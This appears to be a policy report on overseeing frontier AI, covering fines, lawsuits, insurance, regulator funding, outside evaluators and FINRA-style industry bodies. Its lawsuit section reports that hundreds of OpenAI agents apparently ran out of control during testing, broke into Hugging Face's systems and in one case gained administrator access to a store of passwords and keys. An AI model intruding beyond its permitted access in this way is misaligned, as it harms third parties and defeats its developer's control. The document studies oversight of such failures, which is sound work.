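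As a share of revenue, the state fines are close to the FAA's proposed fine on Boeing, which was about 0.005 percent. A regulator with small fines can still enforce its rules if it can also stop production or ground aircraft. The American states have no equivalent power under their frontier AI laws, so enforcement depends much more on the fine.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

Civil liability can make a developer pay even if no regulator acts. A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss, and the compensation depends on the loss. But New York's frontier AI law creates no private right to sue, and California dropped liability provisions from its own, so plaintiffs must rely on other statutes and the general law.

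The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing its agents to access them, without permission (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It also wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

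LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, and OpenAI can argue that it did not knowingly cause the intrusion. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST counters that the company already knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. The court may also have to decide whether LASST can sue at all, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's.

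California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case on November 16. The complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that in one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

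Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim depends on SB 53. The state had already taken the view that the breach fell below that law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and published reports, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

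The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. Californian courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The size of OpenAI's penalty is therefore more uncertain under this old consumer law than under SB 53, which has a higher maximum per violation but would likely involve far fewer violations.

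Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. This is fair, but by itself it is a poor deterrent, because a company that loses its profits only when caught can still expect to gain from a violation. The profits would also be hard to calculate, since the agents were being used in tests and OpenAI was not selling their work.

The most important remedy may be a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models. Disobeying one is contempt of court, so the order would bind the company in a way its own safety framework does not. The nuisance claim could also require OpenAI to pay to repair the harm. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case that Californian cities and counties brought over lead paint. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have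 to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. Both suits are at an early stage, and so far they have brought OpenAI no more than legal fees and bad publicity.

Another weakness of lawsuits, compared with inspection, is that they punish only harm, so a near miss may cost the developer nothing. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models or hosted applications. If a similar failure did no damage, nobody would have much to sue for, even though it could reveal the same fault in the developer's controls.

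### What insurers could do

An insurer that covers a company's liability has a reason to prevent accidents, because it has to pay for them. It can charge a careless customer more, require particular safeguards, or refuse cover. This incentive applies in aviation, where the Montreal Convention of 1999 obliges countries to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. Under the convention, an airline on an international flight must compensate a passenger's injury or death up to roughly $200,000 even if it was not at fault. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were withdrawing most of their cover for third-party damage from war and terrorism, and governments had to step in to keep aircraft flying.

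Insurers could become unofficial regulators of AI in the same way, but they first need a way to estimate the risk. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for each use of an AI system, which regulators and insurers could check automatically. The system would get scores from 0 to 100 in five areas, including the risk of harm and the reliability of human control. It could operate only if its lowest score passed a threshold, so excellent records could not make up for a shutdown mechanism that didn't work. An authority could revoke the certificate after a serious incident, and insurers would know immediately.

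The proposal depends on reliable tests for all five scores, which do not exist for frontier models. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices, and a new model can make those out of date. A fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas car accidents are mostly independent of each other. Some insurers are avoiding these risks, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

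If insurers do offer cover, it may weaken the deterrent unless the price depends on how careful the developer is. Catastrophes are the hardest case, because the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds what the developer is worth. A developer worth $500 billion has no more to lose from an accident that does $5 trillion of damage than from one that does $500 billion. The United States partly addresses this problem for nuclear power. Each large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a common fund of more than $15 billion. None of the EU and state laws on frontier models requires developers to carry insurance.

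## Who pays for oversight

A regulator's funding determines how many people it can employ and who can put pressure on it. The money can come from general taxation, a levy on the companies it supervises, charges on the people who use their products, or dues from member states. In the United States, aviation regulation is funded mainly by charges on users, and banking regulation mainly by levies on banks. The public bodies that test frontier models rely on general taxation, and most are tiny by comparison.

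### Passengers pay for aviation safety

The part of the FAA that certifies aircraft and inspects airlines has $1.80 billion and the equivalent of 7,482 full-time staff in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. For 2027 it requests slightly more, including 45 new positions to work through a certification backlog and put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its suppliers.

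Most of the FAA's operating money comes from people who fly. The Airport and Airway Trust Fund takes in a 7.5 percent tax on domestic fares, a charge of about $5 for each flight, and taxes on air freight and fuel. The fund would supply $13.6 billion of the $14.2 billion the FAA has requested for its operations, which include air traffic control. Neither Boeing nor an airline can threaten to withhold this money, and it grows with air traffic, roughly as the inspectors' workload does.

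Congress still has to renew the taxes and approve the spending. In July 2011 it let the taxes lapse for two weeks. The government lost about $400 million, and the FAA sent nearly 4,000 employees home. Most airlines raised their fares by the amount of the missing tax and kept the money. During the federal shutdown that began in December 2018, the FAA at first sent home many of its safety inspectors.

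The FAA also charges some users directly, but these fees bring in only about $180 million a year. More than 90 percent of that comes from aircraft that cross American airspace without landing, and the government uses it to subsidize flights to small communities. The EU's aviation regulator depends much more on fees, which manufacturers pay when they apply for certification. Each company pays for the work it causes, but the regulator has more reason to keep its applicants happy.

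### Banks pay their own supervisor

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, gets no money from Congress. About 94 percent of its income comes from assessments that banks pay twice a year, according to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. It expects to spend $1.20 billion in 2026 and employ 2,767 people to supervise 961 banks and savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks. It began the year with reserves of $1.76 billion, so it can keep its examiners working through a government shutdown.

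The levy protects the OCC from Congress but not from a change of policy at the top. Its staff of 3,482 shrank by a fifth in one year, and its first priority is now "reducing regulatory burden". In September 2025 it cut the rate it charges on bank assets above $40 billion by 22 percent. The agency kept the lower rates for 2026 and considers them enough to pay for a well-trained staff (Reg Report, *No changes for ‘26 assessment rates at OCC*, 2025).

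A levy is riskier when a few companies pay much of it and can move to another regulator. Before the financial crisis, the mortgage lender Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 percent of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator. Countrywide, also a large mortgage lender, moved to that office from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 2007. The Office of Thrift Supervision had a reputation for leniency. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office, and the OCC took over supervision of federal savings associations in 2011.

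A levy on frontier developers would depend on even fewer payers. If five companies shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the regulator's income. They couldn't easily avoid an American levy while selling in the United States, but they could lobby together to reduce it.

### Dues from member states

International bodies have much less money. ICAO's regular budget is somewhat over 100 million Canadian dollars a year, which countries fund according to their wealth and the size of their aviation industries. FATF probably spends less than €20 million, and its small secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters in Paris. The FAA spends roughly twenty times ICAO's regular budget on safety in the United States.

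These bodies can be small because their members do most of the work. FATF's assessors, for example, are mostly officials on loan from national agencies. Nearly all the money for enforcing the international standards therefore comes from national sources.

Funding an organisation through dues limits companies' influence but gives large members some power over it. In 2025 the United States paused its contributions to the WTO, which were about 11 percent of a budget of roughly 205 million Swiss francs. An international AI agency would probably face the same pressure, because the countries with the largest AI companies would owe the most.

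### Taxpayers fund the AI bodies

The American government's testing group for frontier models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The group began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

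Congress requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Only "up to" $10 million of that is for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as members of the House note in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

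Few people in Washington defend this figure. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) set out a plan to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The same plan would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million.

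A House committee voted unanimously that month to write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year until 2032. The centre gets none of this money until Congress appropriates it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman also favoured a higher amount. In November the centre was still getting $10 million.

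Funding from general taxation keeps the centre independent of AI companies, but not of the White House. A director hired in April 2026 was fired within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would do little for the public if the results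 stayed secret.

Britain spends more, and its AI Security Institute will receive an extra £120 million ($161 million) under the government's October budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Computer Weekly reports that the institute will sit in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It tests models before release but has no statutory power to block their release.

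The package announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also relies on developers' resources. The government will put £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory is not meant to supervise either company. But the government is still deciding how to regulate frontier AI, and it may find it harder to impose strict rules on companies that could contribute more to a public project than it does.

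The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of these bodies, but its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the office gained those powers in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office employs well over a hundred people in total, but many work on promoting AI or funding research.

| Body | Size | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
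| FAA, safety oversight | $1.80 billion; 7,482 staff | Taxes on fares, freight and fuel |
| OCC | $1.20 billion; 2,767 staff | Levy on banks |
| ICAO | Over C$100 million | Dues from member states |
| FATF | Probably under €20 million | Dues from member states |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million before the new money | General taxation |
| US testing centre | $10 million | General taxation |
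| EU AI Office, evaluation unit | 36 staff | EU budget |

### How much would be enough?

Frontier AI looks as well supervised as banking when measured by staff or funding per company. The EU's 36 evaluators would be three for each of the twelve companies that METR listed as having safety frameworks, while the OCC has 2.7 employees for each institution it supervises. The American centre's $10 million comes to $2 million for each of the five leading American developers, compared with $1.2 million for each institution the OCC supervises.

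These averages are misleading because most of the OCC's banks are small and need little attention. In 2012 the agency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase alone, nearly twice as many as the EU has to evaluate every frontier model. They did not prevent the bank from losing more than $6 billion on a series of trades that year. The FAA's numbers are even harder to compare. Its safety staff deal with dozens of airlines, about 5,000 repair stations and more than 800,000 pilots, and some of them handle pilots' medical certificates or drones, work that has no counterpart in AI.

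Developers spend far more than the AI bodies, but the gap overstates how outmatched those bodies are. Alphabet's capital spending was about $91 billion in 2025, mostly for servers and data centres, so it spent the American centre's annual budget roughly every hour. But most of those machines serve customers, and testing a model costs far less than building one. Developers' spending on safety tests would be a better comparison, but they don't publish it in a form that allows one.

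A better way to estimate the budget is to start from the work the regulator would do. Suppose it placed 15 people at each of ten developers and employed another 100 to build tests for biological, cyber and other dangers. The testing group would need to be about the same size for five developers as for fifteen, which is another reason to distrust averages per company. At the OCC's average cost for pay and benefits, about $286,000 a person, these 250 people would cost $72 million a year. Obernolte's $100 million would leave $28 million for computing power and secure offices, which might not be enough. The full $100 million would still be less than 6 percent of the FAA's safety budget.

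A levy could easily raise this much. One-tenth of a percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, about $13 million, is more than the American centre's budget. The EU has a precedent in the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. The first round raised about €45 million. But the law limits the fee to 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide profit, and companies that made a loss paid nothing. A frontier developer can have billions in revenue and still lose money, so a levy on AI would have to be based on revenue or computing power instead.

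### Who pays the outside evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR fill part of the gap left by these small public bodies. METR is funded by donations, including about $17 million received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which collects money from philanthropists. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

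This is a sensible limit, but evaluators still rely on each company for access, and a donor can have a stake in the outcome. Jaan Tallinn, one of the main donors to AI safety organisations, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Many donors like him invested because they were worried about AI, so they wouldn't necessarily want a lenient report. But an evaluator that depends on philanthropy still depends on a small group of people, some of whom own shares in the companies it examines.

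Among other evaluators, Transluce is a nonprofit like METR, while Goodfire is a venture-funded startup whose investors include Anthropic. Goodfire is also one of the four assessors that OpenAI has admitted, so a company partly owned by OpenAI's closest rival is helping to assess OpenAI. The stake is small and Goodfire may well do the work fairly, but financial regulators would at least expect it to disclose a conflict like this.

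### The lesson of credit ratings

The most common worry is that companies will pay their own assessors. In their July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare this to how credit-rating agencies made money before the 2008 financial crisis.

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for this information until around 1970, when the agencies began charging the bonds' issuers, who wanted high ratings. This was tolerable for ordinary company bonds, because an agency had thousands of clients and could risk annoying one of them. But a few investment banks arranged most of the securities made from mortgages, and they could take the next deal to another agency if they disliked a rating.

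In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of that year's top-rated mortgage securities, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. The fees that issuers paid rating agencies don't explain every bad rating, because the agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall. But the fees gave the agencies little reason to look for faults in those models.

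The main problem was that issuers could choose the credit rating agency they paid. Banks also pay for their own supervision, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sets the rate, and a bank cannot pick its examiners. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured-finance security. Congress replaced that plan with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

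AI auditing is likely to have the same weakness, since companies appoint their own auditors under the White House accord. There are even fewer frontier developers than there were banks arranging mortgage securities, so an auditor that lost one client could lose much of its income. A public body could avoid this by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, even if developers had to provide the money.

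### Keeping industry money out of the standards

Nguyen (formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer), Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Duffy propose separating three jobs that a new AI oversight body might otherwise combine: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the shared infrastructure for testing, and evaluating the models. Each job would have its own structure and finances.

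They would keep industry money entirely out of the specifications, where influence would be most valuable, because a lenient definition of "safe" would help every developer for years. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. Industry funding is less dangerous there because outsiders can examine a tool and show that it gives wrong results.

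The division is less clear in practice. If the specification requires a model to be unable to help a novice make a biological weapon, somebody still has to choose the questions and the pass mark, and whoever builds the test makes some of those choices. Evaluators would therefore need to be able to reject a tool that developers had paid for, or build their own.

The source of the neutral money is also unclear. The authors want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence standard-setting. Read strictly, that would rule out even a compulsory levy like the OCC's, leaving taxpayers and philanthropists to pay. The American centre's budget suggests that taxpayers' money will be scarce unless Congress changes its mind. A reasonable compromise would be to make companies pay a levy into the general treasury, with no say in how the government uses it.

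Their argument for neutral funding is stronger abroad. They point out that allied governments would hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The body would also have costs that FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, doesn't have. It would need secure buildings, and many of its staff would need security clearances, because some of its findings would be national secrets and its store of unreleased models from every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

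### Experts are scarcer than money

A larger budget would not automatically produce more inspectors. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. Most of this expertise is now in private companies.

Pay is part of the reason. Most US federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000, and Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers often offer researchers $300,000 to $500,000 before shares. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million each, ten times the American centre's annual budget.

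Funding affects what a regulator can pay. The OCC can set its own pay scales and spends $286,000 a head on staff, compared with about $202,000 for salaries and related expenses in the FAA's safety arm. An AI regulator with a levy and similar freedom could get closer to private-sector pay, though it still couldn't match the best offers. The House bill, by contrast, would limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too.

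Some experts will accept less money for public work. Britain's institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, probably helped by its budget and closeness to government. A centre that loses two directors in four months and cannot publish its results will find it harder to recruit such people.

Many of those who do join will eventually want to return to a developer. Making them wait a year first, as senior bank examiners must, would keep them more independent. But it would also discourage applicants, because few other employers need their skills and a year is a long time to be away from frontier research.

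## Industry bodies under public supervision

An industry body funded by companies can pay market salaries, which most public AI bodies can't. Under supervised self-regulation, a public agency oversees that body to keep the industry from serving only its own interests. The United States has regulated many of its stockbrokers this way since the 1930s, and in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar system for frontier AI.

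### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a private nonprofit organisation with about 3,200 member firms. FINRA says it writes rules for them, examines them, enforces both those rules and federal securities law, and registers their staff.

To change a rule, FINRA generally has to file a proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. For example, FINRA filed changes to its rules on underwriting and private sales of securities on January 22, 2026, and the SEC issued its *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) five days later. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, but rarely does, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

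FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. A firm that contests a charge gets a hearing and can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine firms, suspend them or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for misleading customers and for system outages, among other things. That was about 6 percent of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year, twice the share that the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models.

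A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA can't sue to collect its fines, so someone who leaves the industry can often ignore them. But a firm that wants to stay in business has to pay, because FINRA can expel it. Federal law bars nearly all brokers from dealing with the public unless they belong to a registered association, and FINRA is effectively the only one. Membership was optional when Congress authorised these associations in 1938, although members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

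Because expulsion can put a firm out of business, courts have begun to limit it. The Cato Institute describes how FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through an expedited process. An appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

FINRA also lets many offenders stay in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of these found another job in the industry within a year.

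### What happened in nuclear power and chemicals

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No law requires companies to join, but every American nuclear operator belongs. About every two years, INPO sends a team of around twenty people, including staff from other companies' plants, to watch each plant at work for two weeks. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the result to the operator's chief executive. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learn how the others did.

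INPO cannot fine a plant or shut it down, but a bad grade can cost an operator more in insurance, because the operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can close a plant. Operators also learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident damages all of them, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

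At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO's criticism was much more effective after the federal regulator closed the plant. Rees reports that INPO had criticised the plant's management for years to little effect. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after discovering that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its leadership, and the president resigned and the chairman retired early.

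American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and have averaged around 90 percent since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal rules also became stricter, and competitive power markets gave owners more reason to keep plants running. INPO doesn't publish its grades, so outsiders can't easily judge how good they are. Neither INPO nor the regulator noticed in time that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio. When workers found the hole in 2002, only about a centimetre of steel still held back the pressurised cooling water.

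The chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties. Its Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985, after a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American trade association adopted the programme in 1988 and made its members promise to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention, transport and workers' health. But for more than a decade it didn't require outside inspections, and it expelled no members for failing to follow the codes.

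Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took federal data on toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's releases with what was normal for its size and industry. Members had started out dirtier than comparable firms, and they improved more slowly than non-members.

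Companies chose whether to join, and those with a bad reputation may have been both the most eager to join and the slowest to clean up. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership cut accidents by about 69 percent.

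Who suffers from the breach may explain the difference between the two results. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, so a company gains little by neglecting safety and benefits from other members' advice. Routine pollution mostly harms neighbours, so companies save money by breaking their promises unless somebody punishes them. By the same logic, frontier developers should be fairly willing to help one another protect their models from theft, but much less willing to hold back a profitable model that mainly endangers other people.

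### The Frontier Model Forum

AI already has an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes reports on testing and safety frameworks and helps fund safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, flaws in their models and dangerous new capabilities. INPO similarly circulates lessons from one plant's mishap to all the others.

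Otherwise it has little in common with FINRA:

| Feature | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary |
| Rules | Binding on members | Advice on good practice |
| Public supervisor | SEC approves and can change the rules | None |
| Inspection | At least every four years | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No fines |
| Cost of leaving | The firm's brokerage business | Access to shared information |
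| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None needed |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry, and the chief executive | Representatives of member companies |
| Money | Mostly from the industry | From the industry |

After the Hugging Face breach, the Forum had no inspectors to send to OpenAI and no power to demand its records. Outside evaluators went instead, on terms that OpenAI set.

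Adding inspectors would not make the Forum equivalent to INPO either. Frontier developers are few, as nuclear operators are, and a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could help a badly run plant without losing customers to it. AI companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors. Their industry body also has no equivalent of the federal nuclear regulator to back it.

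### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body modeled on FINRA and overseen by the federal government. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Developers would submit these models up to 30 days before release, the same period as in Executive Order 14409. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, for signs of deception, and for attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the first tests, but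 the body would eventually build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would then have the same source of power as FINRA, because a developer that refused would lose access to the American market. Hassabis expects this requirement to follow quickly, but he doesn't explain who would decide that the tests were reliable. Congress would almost certainly have to act, since a private body can't close a market by itself.

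American electricity companies took nearly forty years to make the same change. In 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-east, they founded a body to write voluntary reliability standards. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards. In 2005 Congress passed a law to make the standards compulsory, and they became enforceable in 2007.

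Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, points out that the plans so far don't describe who checks compliance or what happens when a developer disputes a result. He would have examiners audit developers from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They would also audit models that companies use only internally, which Hassabis's pre-release review could miss. If the industry body failed to write a rule by a deadline, its public supervisor could write one. The supervisor could also punish developers directly, so the industry body would have a reason to act first.

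Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products could be illegal under competition law, so Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety.

### The White House plan

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and Trump's chief of staff was reviewing it, according to the Bloomberg story (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). The plan was supposed to appeal both to banks that feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and to AI companies that had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market. It was unclear what the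 regulator would test, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do.

The SEC has the most experience of any agency in supervising self-regulating industry bodies, but Thomas objects that it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge a model's dangers. He would move the government's existing testing centre out of NIST and build the supervisor around it. The centre has the expertise, but it is too small and unsettled to oversee a wealthy industry body.

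Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's proposal. Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These executives agreed that someone should test frontier models before release, but disagreed on whether the government should have the final say.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. In early September, Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) said the administration was reportedly still considering the idea. The accord that Trump and six executives signed later that month creates no such body, and none exists as of early December. Thomas argues that the president could start without Congress,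 by using the Defense Production Act to shield a voluntary body from competition law and by buying AI only from companies that follow the body's standards. Such a body could exclude a developer from government contracts but not from the rest of the market.

### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Hassabis's plan partly guards against this by exempting models below the frontier. But a start-up whose model became good enough to compete with Google's would face tests that Google had helped to write. Those tests could unintentionally favour large companies, for instance by requiring security that only they can afford.

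William Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, thinks direct government regulation is the greater danger to newcomers. In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (2026), he suggests that leading AI companies support government control because it would protect their dominance. This argument proves little, because several leading companies also support the FINRA model.

Thomas proposes taking the most important decisions away from the members. The supervisor, not the industry body, would decide which companies count as frontier developers. Members would elect the industry's representatives instead of having one seat each, and independent governors would outnumber those representatives by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the body, so that no developer could use its contribution as leverage.

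FINRA's history is a good reason to write these protections into the statute. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices to at least 25 cents. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the market adequately and that dealers had too much influence over the association, which then had to give more seats to people from outside the industry.

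FINRA wants to give industry a majority on its board again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Under a proposal it filed on November 2, industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. On the smallest board allowed, seven industry governors could outvote the five public governors and the chief executive. FINRA argues that the conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that more industry expertise would help the board. Public governors would keep their majority on the audit committee. The argument about Nasdaq is reasonable, but FINRA's governors would still be regulating their own firms. The SEC has not yet approved the change.

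### Warnings from the 2008 financial crisis

Steele thinks industry bodies could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. The 2008 crisis offers some support for this view. From 2004 the SEC supervised five large American investment banks under a programme that they could join or leave freely. By late September 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had been forced into sales, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said it was abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". Because a public agency ran the programme, its failure is not evidence for or against industry bodies as such, but it does count against the first stage of Hassabis's plan if that stage lasts long.

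FINRA's own failure in those years was a different one: it was slow to act on warnings about Allen Stanford. Stanford, a Texas financier, ran a fraud of about $7 billion by selling certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua, partly through a brokerage that FINRA regulated. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that several people had warned it years earlier. Its staff had hesitated, partly because they doubted that an offshore bank's certificates counted as securities. An AI body limited to testing models for a few named dangers could have the same difficulty, because nobody would be responsible for other harms.

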